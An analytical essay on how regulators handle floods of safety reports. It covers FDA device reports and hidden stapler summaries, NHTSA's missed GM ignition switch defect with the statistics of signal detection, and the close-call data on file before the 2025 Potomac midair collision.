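The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year. The number of device records in MAUDE, its database of these reports, rose from about 172,000 for 2007 to 2.9 million for 2025. Device records can outnumber reports because one event may involve several devices. Many reports describe the same problems. In reports received between late April and late August 2026, the most common problem code was an implant's failure to bond with bone, with 172,790 entries in openFDA, the agency's public data service. Inaccurate results or readings came second, with 156,996.

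Companies can file many reports and still leave events out. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a study which found that FDA had let some companies file incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 events went uncounted as a result.

Official sources give much less information about staffing than about the volume of reports. FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review two to four million reports a year (*Medical Device Recalls*, 2025). GAO's audit found that FDA had too few staff to check how manufacturers were carrying out recalls, and a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped FDA from filling three recall posts. The recall staff are not the people who read incident reports, so the audit does not show how many people FDA has reading them. FDA's data page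 does not give a number either.

The number that FDA would need is easy to estimate. If a person spends five minutes on each of two million reports, the reading takes

2,000,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 166,700 hours,

and at 1,800 working hours a year that is about 93 full-time readers. The answer depends heavily on the minutes per report.

| Reports a year | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 15 minutes each |
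|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 19 readers | 93 readers | 278 readers |
| 4 million | 37 readers | 185 readers | 556 readers |

If FDA still had the 15 analysts it had in 1997, they would have 49 seconds for each of two million reports. Unless the staff has grown many times over, "review" must include sorting by computer. It did in the 1990s, when a computer screened reports of known complications and passed only a sample to the analysts.

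Ninety-three readers is a plausible number. FDA's whole device reporting programme used about 80 full-time posts in 1996, including computer support and field staff. Assuming each reader costs $200,000 a year with overheads, 93 would cost $18.6 million a year. That is about half of what FDA says it costs to run the seven databases it is replacing, which is about $37 million a year.

An office could read every report and still not analyse them together. If ten reports of a new fault arrive in a year and the office hands them out at random among 93 readers, there is a 61% chance that no reader receives more than one. Readers need to specialise by type of device, as FDA's did in 1997, and to code what they read so that others can find it.

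### Reports outside the public database

FDA responded to the volume of reports by letting companies report in bulk. In Kaiser Health News' 2019 investigation *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler recalled that about 15 reviewers faced thousands of reports a month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". Alternative summary reporting, which ran from 1997 to June 2019, let some manufacturers send a spreadsheet of well-known problems with particular devices every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing individual reports. Deaths still had to be reported individually, with a few exceptions for heart valves.

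This was sensible triage, because an analyst learns more about a familiar failure from a trend than from 500 nearly identical narratives, and has more time for unfamiliar failures. But the spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the public database. FDA says their format was incompatible with it. FDA at first published the list of exempt devices, which was short, but by the time of the investigation about 100 devices were exempt and FDA declined to provide a complete list. Robert Califf, who was a deputy commissioner and then commissioner of FDA between 2015 and 2017, told the reporters he had never heard of the programme.

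More than 480,000 events went into these spreadsheets in 2017, about a third of the year's total, which Medtech Insight's *FDA Awash In Adverse Events* put at 1,459,928. The programme accumulated more than six million records over its lifetime.

Other exemptions also made the public counts misleading, because they let companies report many injuries or deaths in one filing. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries, which anyone counting rows in the MAUDE database would have counted as one. Makers of some heart devices could summarise deaths recorded in medical registries, up to 347 in a single filing. One of these companies, Edwards Lifesciences, said that the arrangement prevented duplicate reports from several sources, which are a real problem in MAUDE.

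### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue or a blood vessel and seals it at the same time. If the seal fails on a major vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a stapler lock up during an appendix operation, searched the FDA's public database for similar cases, and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, but the summary files for that year held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

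FDA held both the public reports and the summary reports. One of its officials, S. Lori Brown, published an analysis in 2004 that counted more than 5,100 summary reports in 28 months and called the 112 publicly reported deaths from 1994 to 2001 a "reason for concern". Outsiders could see only the public reports, so to a surgeon choosing a stapler, or an engineer advising a hospital on what to buy, the product seemed hardly ever to fail. A former device company manager told Kaiser Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports and not mention the rest.

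The public database did contain a warning about staplers, but companies had probably filed most of the reports under staples, where a search for staplers would have missed them. FDA announced in March 2019 that between January 2011 and March 2018 it had received more than 41,000 individual reports about staplers and the staples they implant, yet public reports on staplers alone numbered only 18 in 2011 and 84 in 2016.

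FDA later added the summary reports to the count. Below, the figures for individual reports come from *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples* (Mulero, 2019). The combined figures come from *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*, a page by ECRI, a non-profit institute that studies device safety.

| | Individual reports, January 2011 to March 2018 | Individual and summary reports since 2011 |
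|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | Almost 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | Over 32,000 | 98,404 |

The two counts may end on different dates, but nearly all of the difference between them is in malfunctions. Most of the deaths and serious injuries were already in the individual reports.

FDA sent hospitals and doctors a letter warning about staplers the day after the Kaiser Health News story made the figures public. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that FDA also planned new labelling guidance and a public meeting on whether to move staplers out of Class I, the category for the lowest-risk devices. In June 2019 FDA ended alternative summary reporting, revoked the exemptions and released the old files. By October 2021 it had reclassified staplers and issued the guidance. The dates alone do not prove that the story caused the warning, because FDA can hardly have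 analysed seven years of reports overnight and the reporters had been questioning it for months.

The case nearly proves that something was lost. The reports contained the information, Brown's article shows that an analysis was feasible by 2004, and FDA could presumably have taken the steps it took from 2019 to 2021 much earlier. It is harder to say how many injuries acting earlier would have prevented, partly because nobody can calculate a malfunction rate without knowing how often surgeons used the devices.

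### Ways to cope with the volume

An agency with more reports than it can read has six main choices, and most agencies will combine several.

| Choice | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hire readers | A person sees every narrative | The cost rises with the volume |
| Read a sample | A cheap view of common problems | Misses rare ones |
| Sort by severity | Deaths come first | Early warnings come last |
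| Accept summaries | Trends in known problems | Loses the details of each event |
| Use software | Screens every report | Cannot repair poor reports or do the follow-up |
| Collect less | Saves time for companies and the agency | Nobody can go back for what was never collected |

Sampling works better for common problems than for rare ones. If analysts read a random tenth of all reports, a fault that produces 100 reports a year will almost certainly turn up at least twice, but one that produces ten has only a 26% chance. Sampling hospitals instead of reports has a different purpose. ECRI proposed in the 1990s that only a sample of hospitals should report, and in 2002 FDA started MedSun, a network that grew to 350 hospitals and other facilities and trained their staff. In 2007, 252 of them sent reports, compared with 267 of the many thousands of facilities outside the network. The Institute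 of Medicine found that MedSun's reports were better and also covered near misses. MedSun supplements the general duty to report, which still applies to every hospital.

FDA has always sorted reports by severity, and any agency would want to read about a death before a faulty display. But severity depends partly on luck. The same stapler misfire is reported as a malfunction if the surgeon sutures the vessel in time and as a death if not. Reviewers should therefore also consider whether a failure is new and whether reports of it are increasing.

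The old programme has ended, but manufacturers can still submit some reports as summaries. According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a voluntary scheme now lets them summarise malfunctions of eligible devices, and FDA issued final guidance for it in August 2024. These summaries are public, which corrects the worst fault of the old programme. Analysts still have to count the events in each summary rather than the number of summaries.

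Earlier software did not meet FDA's expectations. In 1997 FDA expected MAUDE to calculate trends and let analysts rely less on reading individual reports. In 2009 it was counting on a database due the following year. When FDA launched the current system in 2026, it described the old ones as "outdated and fragmented" and said they had created "blind spots". Combining the databases should make searching easier, but software that sorts reports by code can only sort them as well as they are coded. In openFDA's 2026 figures, 17,981 entries carry a code for insufficient information and 15,295 carry a code meaning that no suitable code exists. Reports of a new kind of failure are especially likely to fall into the second group.

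Programs that read the narratives can sort those reports too, but they cannot supply a missing model number or ensure that a hospital keeps a broken device for testing. If software picked out 1% of two million reports and a person spent two hours on each, the work would occupy 22 people for a year, more than the whole team of analysts in 1997.

### The case for abolishing malfunction reports

Shapiro argued in 2010 that manufacturers should report only deaths and serious injuries. He started from the inspector general's finding that FDA assigned a tenth of malfunction reports to analysts and read many of those late. Unread reports cannot have made devices safer, and he pointed out that devices had improved greatly over 26 years without them.

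Meanwhile, companies had to decide whether each malfunction would be "likely" to cause serious harm if it happened again, which is often guesswork. FDA inspectors spent time looking for malfunctions that companies had failed to report, and the agency then left the resulting reports unread. Malfunctions also made up the largest share of reports, and Shapiro expected that analysing them would obscure more than it revealed. With fewer reports, FDA might read every report of real harm on time. He concluded that those who wanted to keep the requirement to report malfunctions should have to justify it.

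The argument is serious, and some of FDA's history supports it. One report can be enough when the harm is plain. In February 1985 an infant was electrocuted and died when a sibling plugged the leads of a breathing monitor into a power cord. By June FDA had issued a safety alert, and it asked 31 manufacturers to check their designs. Each manufacturer either changed its design or explained why its device was safe.

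Manufacturers made the same proposal to GAO in 1997. An FDA official responded that malfunction reports could be dropped only if the purpose of reporting was to learn that a device is dangerous after it has killed or injured someone, rather than before.

Shapiro's evidence also proves less than he claims. It shows that FDA did not read the reports, but not whether they were worth reading. The same reasoning would justify abolishing the five-day reports, since FDA read hardly any of those on time, but nobody proposes that. FDA would not necessarily have read a smaller file promptly either, since it was late with a category of only 54 reports a year.

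Manufacturers told GAO that FDA could instead examine their malfunction records during factory inspections. But an inspector sees one company's records at a time and may miss a fault that several companies share. GAO had also found in 1992 that FDA was not inspecting many makers of medium- and high-risk devices every two years, the interval the law required.

The reply has a weakness too, because it rests more on logic than on cases. Staplers are not a clear example of malfunctions giving the first warning, because deaths were on record from 1994. The summary files do show how much more common malfunctions were, with more than 200 for every death.

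On balance, changing how companies report malfunctions would be a better reform than no longer collecting the reports. Companies could report familiar malfunctions in public, coded summaries that state the number of events, and send a full report when a failure is new or becoming more common. This would address most of Shapiro's complaint about cost. His demand for proof is also fair, and FDA could meet it by recording, for every recall and safety alert, which reports prompted it and how many of them described malfunctions.

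## Detecting patterns across reports, and the General Motors switch defect

The ignition switch turned too easily in several small cars that General Motors (GM) sold from the 2003 model year onward. A driver's knee against the key ring, or a bump in the road, could move it from "run" to "accessory" or "off". The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. NHTSA began receiving complaints about the fault in 2003. It considered an investigation in November 2007 but decided against one. GM announced its first recall in February 2014. According to CNNMoney (2015), GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

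Autoblog (2015) pointed out that the fund's lawyers did no technical evaluations and that 61% of the eligible claims involved another possible factor, such as drunk driving or an unworn seat belt. The figure of 124 therefore counts the death claims that the fund accepted, and nobody has shown that the switch caused every one of those deaths.

GM failed first. Its engineers proposed solutions in early 2005 and the company did not act on them, according to *GM Cobalt ignition problem*, an Associated Press investigation in The Christian Science Monitor. But NHTSA had thousands of reports about these cars, and some described the fault exactly.

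### The early warning data

A law passed in 2000 requires carmakers to send NHTSA early warning data every quarter. Some are only counts, and others are documents about single events.

| What carmakers file | Can NHTSA trace it to one vehicle? |
|---|---|
| Counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' field reports | Only by asking the carmaker |
| Field reports from people other than dealers, such as a company employee's account of a stall | Yes |
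| Every claim or notice of a death or injury | Yes |

Carmakers sort these events under 24 codes for parts and conditions, such as "Steering", "Electrical" and "Air bags". None of the codes is for the ignition. NHTSA also takes complaints directly from owners, which are its main source for finding defects.

From 2003 to 2013, GM filed about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled, and owners sent NHTSA 9,266 complaints. These totals cover every kind of problem, and far fewer reports pointed to the switch. *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014), a GM slide, lists 23 allegations that air bags had failed to deploy and 26 complaints of the ignition going off while driving, among 778,563 vehicles. A similar GM slide (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014) lists six allegations and nine complaints among another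 840,153 vehicles. Together, the slides list about one report for every 25,000 cars.

### The decision in 2007

In March 2007 one of NHTSA's early warning analysts noticed that air bags were failing to deploy in the Chevrolet Cobalt and referred the problem to colleagues who screen for defects. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (Friedman, 2014), the testimony of NHTSA's acting head to Congress, states that the referral was based on 43 incidents. By September a screener had proposed investigating the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths.

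A panel turned the proposal down in November and recorded no reason. Staff later said its members thought the air bags had not deployed because the occupants were unbelted and the cars had left the road. Friedman added that the staff believed air bags stayed armed for up to 60 seconds after a loss of power, so a switch in the "accessory" position did not seem to explain why they had failed to deploy.

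NHTSA's staff also disagreed about whether there was a pattern. An air bag investigator told the panel that the Cobalt and Ion had about the same rate of complaints as comparable cars. But the division that proposed the investigation had written that it saw a pattern "that does not exist in their peers", as quoted in The Safety Record's *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"*.

NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended the meeting, wrote that this looked like a case "we want to jump on". The screener who had proposed the investigation was told to watch for further cases but left in 2008, and nobody took over the task. In 2010 another screener considered reviving the proposal but decided against it because the rate of complaints had fallen.

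By then a state trooper had worked out the connection. In October 2006 a 2005 Cobalt hit trees in Wisconsin, killing two teenagers. The trooper who reconstructed the crash searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints of 2005 Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or ignition. The trooper concluded in February 2007 that the key had probably slipped to "accessory" and kept the air bags from deploying. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, and neither noted the finding.

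### The 2015 audit

After the recall, the Secretary of Transportation asked the department's inspector general what NHTSA had known. The auditors reviewed the files, interviewed staff, watched the screening and consulted outside statisticians. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published their findings in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

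The first problem was the codes, of which NHTSA had 24 for vehicles with more than 15,000 parts on average. When carmakers asked how to apply them, NHTSA's analysts declined to advise. GM filed one employee's account of a knee switching off a Cobalt under "Engine and Engine Cooling", and a similar account of a Pontiac under "Electrical". It filed a service bulletin about keys turning by accident under "Steering", and the Wisconsin deaths under none of the listed systems. The inspector general told the Senate that such coding "may have masked potential trends" (Scovel, 2015, *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects*). NHTSA's contractors also made mistakes, such as entering a 2003 complaint about a knee hitting the keys of a Saturn Ion as a fault in the headlight switch.

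NHTSA also did not check what carmakers sent. It had never used its power to inspect their records, and the director of the defects office told the auditors that the agency relied on the "honor system". One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA staff asked that company about inconsistencies, but the agency took no action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

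NHTSA ran several statistical tests on the data without working out what the results would look like if no car had a defect, so it could not tell an unusual score from an ordinary fluctuation. The staff who interpreted the scores had no training in statistics. One test gave different results when they ran it twice on the same data, and managers did not regard this as a problem. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer word-processor format that NHTSA's text filter could not open. Partly for that reason, staff read only one of 13 relevant Cobalt field reports before the recall, and they noticed the gap only afterwards.

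Complaints from owners went first to a single employee, who spent half the day on other duties. There had been at least 40,000 complaints a year since 2010, and there were nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 each working day. The employee forwarded about 10% of them to eight specialist screeners and set the rest aside. Between the start of 2013 and the GM recall, the employee forwarded only 27 of the 926 complaints about the cars to be recalled, or about 3%. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front air bags had not deployed, and the specialists closed them with remarks such as "no actionable trend indicated".

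NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It also pointed out that over ten years its defects office, with 8 screeners, 4 early warning analysts and 16 investigators, had conducted 1,060 investigations, which led to 1,889 recalls. Its methods evidently worked for many defects, but they worked badly for a rare one that drivers and companies described in several different ways.

### Comparing shares of reports

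When the exposure is unknown, an analyst cannot calculate a rate but can still compare shares of reports. In disproportionality analysis, which drug safety researchers use widely, the analyst checks whether a given problem makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio. In this invented file, model X has 200 reports and all other models have 9,000.

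| | Sudden loss of power | Every other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other models | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Loss of power makes up 6% of the reports on model X (12 of 200) and 1% of the reports on the other models (90 of 9,000), a ratio of 6. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 3.3 to 10.8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The ratio shows that owners' reports about model X mention loss of power unusually often, but it does not measure how often the car loses power. It also depends on the car's other defects. Suppose model X also has a power steering defect, and owners send in 400 more reports about it. Loss of power then falls to 12 of 600 reports, or 2%, and the ratio drops from 6 to 2, although the car is just as likely to lose power as before. The Cobalt had this complication, because it also had fuel leaks and a power steering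 fault that NHTSA did investigate. To allow for this, an analyst can recalculate the ratio without the reports of known problems.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. The Associated Press counted complaints of stalling over nine years for five small cars of the 2005–2007 model years. The Toyota Corolla had 228, the Cobalt 164, the Honda Civic 60, the Ford Focus 25 and the Mazda 3 19. The Cobalt's count is about twice the average of the other four. However, the Corolla also had a stalling defect, for which Toyota recalled nearly 1.3 million cars in 2010. Without the Corolla, the Cobalt's count is almost five times the average. The five cars did not sell equally well, but the counts show how one defective car can make another look normal. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to peer comparisons for this reason, telling the Associated Press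 that he did not believe in "innocence by association".

### Small counts

Ratios behave badly when there are few reports. To see why, it helps to compare the number of reports with the number an analyst would expect. In the invented file, 102 of all 9,200 reports concern loss of power. If model X were typical, its 200 reports should include 200 × 102 ÷ 9,200, or about 2.2. It has 12, which is 5.4 times as many. (This is slightly below 6 because the expected number now includes model X's own reports.)

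Now take a rare model for which the expected number is 0.05. A single report gives a ratio of 20, and two give 40. A list in order of these ratios would have hundreds of such flukes at the top. Analysts deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each ratio toward 1 and pulls hardest where the numbers are smallest. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number. For model X this gives

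(12 + 0.5) ÷ (2.2 + 0.5) ≈ 4.6.

| Reports observed | Reports expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 |

Model X's score falls only slightly, and the single report now scores well below it. Two reports of a very rare event still score almost as high as model X's twelve, which seems reasonable because two such events would justify a phone call. The 0.5 is a convention. With a larger number, the analyst needs stronger evidence and is slower to notice a new fault.

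This matters for the switch defect because there were few complaints about it. Ausick (2014), in *Feds Ignored Complaints about GM Defect That Led to 13 Deaths*, reported that The New York Times found an average of two related complaints a month from 2003 onward. NHTSA was receiving tens of thousands of complaints a year about other problems.

### Changes over time

Trend tests look for a rise in reports of one problem with one product. Suppose a model averages four reports a quarter, and one quarter brings nine. If reports follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of nine or more in a given quarter is about 2%. But over ten years, the chance that at least one of the 40 quarters reaches nine is 58%, even if the underlying rate has not changed. Analysts therefore usually want a rise to last before they act on it.

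Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, most of them staff of the company DrivePulse, built a system of this kind for NHTSA's complaints and described it in a 2026 conference paper, *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*. For each model and group of parts, the system calculates a daily score from the past year's complaints. The score compares shares, then multiplies the difference by the logarithm of the number of complaints, so that a single complaint scores zero. The system flags a model when its average score over 180 days is above a set level with 99% confidence. It merges flagged periods less than a year apart and drops those with too few complaints.

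The method has some technical weaknesses. The paper's formula compares, for example, a car's share of all engine complaints with the engine's share of all complaints, so a popular car could get a high (bad) score just because it sells well. This may be a slip in the write-up, because in the paper's example the popular Honda Accord gets a good score and the much rarer Land Rover Discovery does not. Each daily score also covers a whole year, so scores on neighbouring days rest on nearly the same complaints. A test that treated 180 daily scores as independent would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

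A trend test can also miss a defect that has been present from the start. The faulty switches were in the cars when they left the factory, so the level of complaints would probably have been too high all along, but not necessarily rising. In 2010 NHTSA was reassured because the rate of injury crashes without air bag deployment in 2005 and 2006 Cobalts had fallen by nearly half since 2007. That decline suggested that the problem was not getting worse, but it did not show that the earlier rate had been acceptable.

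### Duplicates and free text

Before calculating any of these figures, an analyst has to find reports that describe the same event. NHTSA received two complaints in December 2007 about one crash of a 2006 Cobalt. If four of model X's twelve reports were duplicates, removing them would leave 8 of 196 and lower its ratio from 6 to about 4.1. Matching the vehicle number, date and place finds most duplicates.

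It is better to link duplicates than to delete them, because each may contain something the others lack. NHTSA had several documents about the Wisconsin crash, including the trooper's report, data from the car's event recorder showing the power in "accessory", and a study by its own special crash investigators. The investigators said they sent their study to the defects office in April 2007, and the office told the auditors that its staff did not review it. Friedman testified that the final version was not finished until 2008. Either way, a preliminary version that mentioned the switch position was in the defects database before the panel met.

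Searching the free text of reports can find those that were miscoded. A search for "knee", "key" and "shut off" would have found the complaint filed under headlights, along with field reports filed under engines and electrics. The trooper probably did little more than a search like this. By 2014 NHTSA had begun using language-processing software to help the people who read its complaints.

Language models can now group reports that describe the same thing in different words. Jones and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model now well behind the best, to summarise the complaints in each flagged period. They did not use the summaries to flag periods. They also did not report how often the summaries were right, so their work shows that producing such summaries takes little computing power, but not that an analyst can rely on them for coding reports.

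To find out, an agency would have two people independently code each report in a random sample, then compare the model's codes with those on which the two agreed. The model's accuracy should be judged against that of the agency's existing records, which was poor at NHTSA. The agency's first screener estimated that owners named the wrong part in 50–75% of complaints. An internal audit found that about half of the specialist screeners' notes were wrong or lacked critical information.

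Even an accurate model produces many false matches when the fault is rare. Suppose that 200 of 78,000 complaints concern the ignition, and that a model finds 95% of these and wrongly labels 1% of the others as ignition complaints. It will list 190 real cases and 778 false ones, so only about a fifth of the list is correct. The list is still an excellent first filter, since a person can read 968 complaints in a few days, but as a count of ignition complaints it would be nearly five times too high. The analyst should also check whether the errors are spread evenly across products, because a model that mislabels one maker's terms as a different fault could create a false signal or hide a real one.

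### False alarms

An office that runs these tests every quarter on every product will get many false alarms. Suppose it tests 10,000 pairs of product and problem, and 20 of them reflect a real defect. If each harmless pair has a 1% chance of looking unusual, the tests will flag about 100 of them by chance. If the tests also find 16 of the 20 real defects, the office will have about 116 signals, of which roughly one in seven is real.

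With a stricter threshold of 0.1%, only about ten signals appear by chance, but the test also misses more of the real defects, especially the rare ones. The right threshold depends on how many signals the office can follow up and how much harm a missed defect could do, so a looser threshold makes sense for problems that kill people.

Without a base case, NHTSA did not know how many false alarms to expect. One way to build a base case is to shuffle the problem codes at random among the reports and run the tests again. Shuffling breaks any real link between a product and a problem, so any signals that remain are due to chance. If the real file produces 116 signals and the shuffled files produce 100 on average, most of the 116 are probably false alarms. The statisticians whom the auditors consulted recommended another check, which is to see whether a signal found in one part of the data also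 appears in the rest.

A second source of reports can help in the same way. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints from owners, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the reports from carmakers. This may be partly because people killed in a crash cannot file complaints. Only three of the 9,266 complaints about the recalled cars mentioned a death, compared with about 90 of GM's reports.

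Jones and colleagues' system illustrates how much work signals create. It flagged 15,490 periods in NHTSA's complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about 530 a year, while NHTSA opened about 106 investigations a year in the decade before the audit. The researchers say they cannot calculate a false alarm rate because nobody knows what caused most of the flagged periods.

### Publicity, silence and cause

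People are more likely to report a problem after hearing about it, so a recall or news story can produce a burst of reports about old events. A disproportionality test will then flag the product that was in the news. Some of the Corolla's 228 stalling complaints may have followed its own investigation and recall. If so, the nine-year total is a poor basis for judging NHTSA's 2007 decision. Analysts can reduce this bias by sorting reports by event date and testing the period before the publicity separately.

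Under-reporting distorts shares less than rates, provided it affects all problems equally. If only one owner in ten reports any problem, every number in the table for model X shrinks by the same factor and the ratio stays at 6. But people report some problems more than others. An owner whose car stalls once and restarts may not report it. For years NHTSA also sent Cobalt owners form letters saying that it had too little information to establish a trend, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to write.

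A signal does not establish a cause, even when chance and publicity are ruled out. Air bags could have failed to deploy more often in Cobalts because young drivers bought the cars, drove them off the road and did not wear seat belts. The panel believed roughly this, and the hypothesis was sensible, because air bag systems are designed not to fire in some of those crashes. The panel's mistake was to accept it without testing it. An investigator could have looked at crashes on the road with belted drivers, and checked the event recorders to see whether the power was on. NHTSA's special investigators studied three fatal Cobalt crashes, in 2005, 2006 and 2009, and the recorder showed "accessory" in all three. Two of those results were available before the panel met. Friedman noted that cars often lose power during a crash, so two results were not proof, but they were a good reason to ask for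 more recorders.

### Would these methods have found the switch defect?

Even a skilled analyst probably could not have detected the switch defect from the carmakers' 24 codes alone. In the invented example, suppose that model X's twelve reports of lost power are divided among engine, electrical and steering codes, with five going to engines. If engine problems normally make up 10% of reports, model X would have about 20 engine reports anyway, and the five bring it to 25. Its ratio is then 1.25, and a harmless model would reach 25 by chance about one time in six. The other two codes would show an even smaller excess.

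Center for Auto Safety staff argued that codes this broad reveal only the most obvious defects. Two independent researchers, Alice and Randy Whitfield, had proposed adding a code for the type of failure to the existing code for the part, according to The Safety Record's *Inspector Agrees with SRS* (2015). Coding the switch reports as both "ignition" and "moved by itself" would have kept them together.

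The air bags did have a code, however, and NHTSA's analysts noticed that pattern in 2007. They lacked a sound test of whether it exceeded chance, which might have settled the argument between the two comparisons. They also lacked a link from the air bag reports to the stalling reports. NHTSA's own later review, as described in the National Law Review, concluded that the agency had not realised that the air bags lost power when the switch left "run". An analyst who did not know this had no reason to compare the two groups of reports, and disproportionality analysis would not have revealed the connection. Reading the reports might have, since the trooper had described it plainly in one of them.

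When Jones and colleagues tested their system on the General Motors case, it flagged 19 of 24 recalled models before the recall, on average 7.4 years early. It flagged the Saturn Ion in May 2004 and, based on 29 complaints in twelve months, the Cobalt in June 2006.

This result depends heavily on hindsight. The researchers started from the list of recalled models, kept only flagged periods for electrical problems, and then kept only those whose summary contained the word "ignition". An analyst in 2006 would have had none of these clues and would have seen the Cobalt among hundreds of other flags. "Electrical" also covers lights and sensors, so some of the early flags may have had nothing to do with the switch. The earliest came 16 years before the recall, when neither the Ion nor the Cobalt existed. The researchers also emphasize that 18 of the 29 early flags fell between 2001 and 2007, when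 they say GM knew of the defect. But if the flags had been spread evenly from 2001 until the recall, about 15 or 16 would have fallen in those years, and according to the paper, GM's engineers learned of the fault only in 2004 or 2005. A fairer test would count how many models that were never recalled had equally strong "ignition" flags. The researchers call the case a proof of concept.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee majority staff's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that NHTSA had "ample information" to identify a potential defect by 2007. The staff also had the benefit of hindsight, and the best protection against that is to rely on what people wrote before the recall. The trooper explained the mechanism in February 2007, NHTSA's screening division saw a pattern that other cars lacked, and the head of enforcement wanted to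 pursue it.

By 2014 NHTSA had opened an investigation of Tesla after two fires without injuries, and one of older Porsches after ten complaints of coolant leaks. It closed the Porsche investigation without finding a defect. The 2007 panel had 29 complaints, 14 field reports and four fatal crashes to consider. Opening an investigation would have been well within what the agency later considered normal, and would have committed it only to asking questions.

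It is less certain that the questions would have brought a recall. Friedman said GM held critical information that would probably have changed NHTSA's approach. According to Automotive Fleet, when the early warning staff had asked about several of the crashes, GM gave little information and invoked legal privilege, and NHTSA did not press it further. A formal investigation would have put more pressure on GM to answer. A recall in 2008 would have started repairs about six years earlier. The number of lives saved would have depended on how many owners brought in their cars, and the fund's figures do not establish how many of the later deaths the switch caused.

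## Acting on near-miss data before the 2025 Washington air collision

NHTSA's 2007 panel never decided whether the Cobalt's air bag failures formed a pattern. Air traffic controllers at Reagan National Airport in Washington, by contrast, had marked the dangerous place on a map at least two years before two aircraft collided there.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines was arriving in Washington from Kansas with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac River for a pilot's annual evaluation. The two aircraft collided half a mile from the airport, and all 67 people died.

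The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet had been heading for the main runway when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, whose approach crosses Route 4. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to keep clear of another aircraft by eye. The controller agreed, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

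The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and also runs air traffic control, so it had drawn the route, employed the controllers and held most of the data.

### What was on file

NTSB's investigators found records of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport in several separate systems. These are the main ones.

| Record | How it arises | Period | What it contained | Rate |
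|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' safety reports | Voluntary | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters, among 16,116 reports | 18 a year |
| Controllers' safety reports | Voluntary | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 close calls, among 520 reports | 2 a year |
| Controllers' occurrence reports | Mandatory | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls, among 172,518 reports | 8 a year |
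| Radar tracks, whole airport | Automatic | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 approaches within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Collision-avoidance alerts | Automatic | April 2023 to March 2025 | 366 alerts within 10 nautical miles, involving any kind of aircraft | 15 a month |
| Radar tracks, helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | Automatic | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet | 5.6 a month, as published |

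These figures overlap and measure different things, so they can't be added together. The widest measure is the 15,214 approaches within a nautical mile (about 6,000 feet) of a helicopter, which occurred in 1.6% of commercial take-offs and landings at the airport. With tighter limits of 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, the same radar data contain 85 events, or about one in every 11,000 take-offs and landings. Pilots also filed 85 reports, but the matching number is a coincidence.

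Cockpit equipment warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The 366 alerts in the table are all of the second kind. Airline flight recorders show that helicopters set off 78 such alerts from 2021 to 2024, or 1.6 a month. Analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied the 366 alerts, which ground receivers had picked up, and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. Of those, 56 involved helicopters, which is at least 2.3 a month. The two rates may differ because the recorder data cover only airlines that share them.

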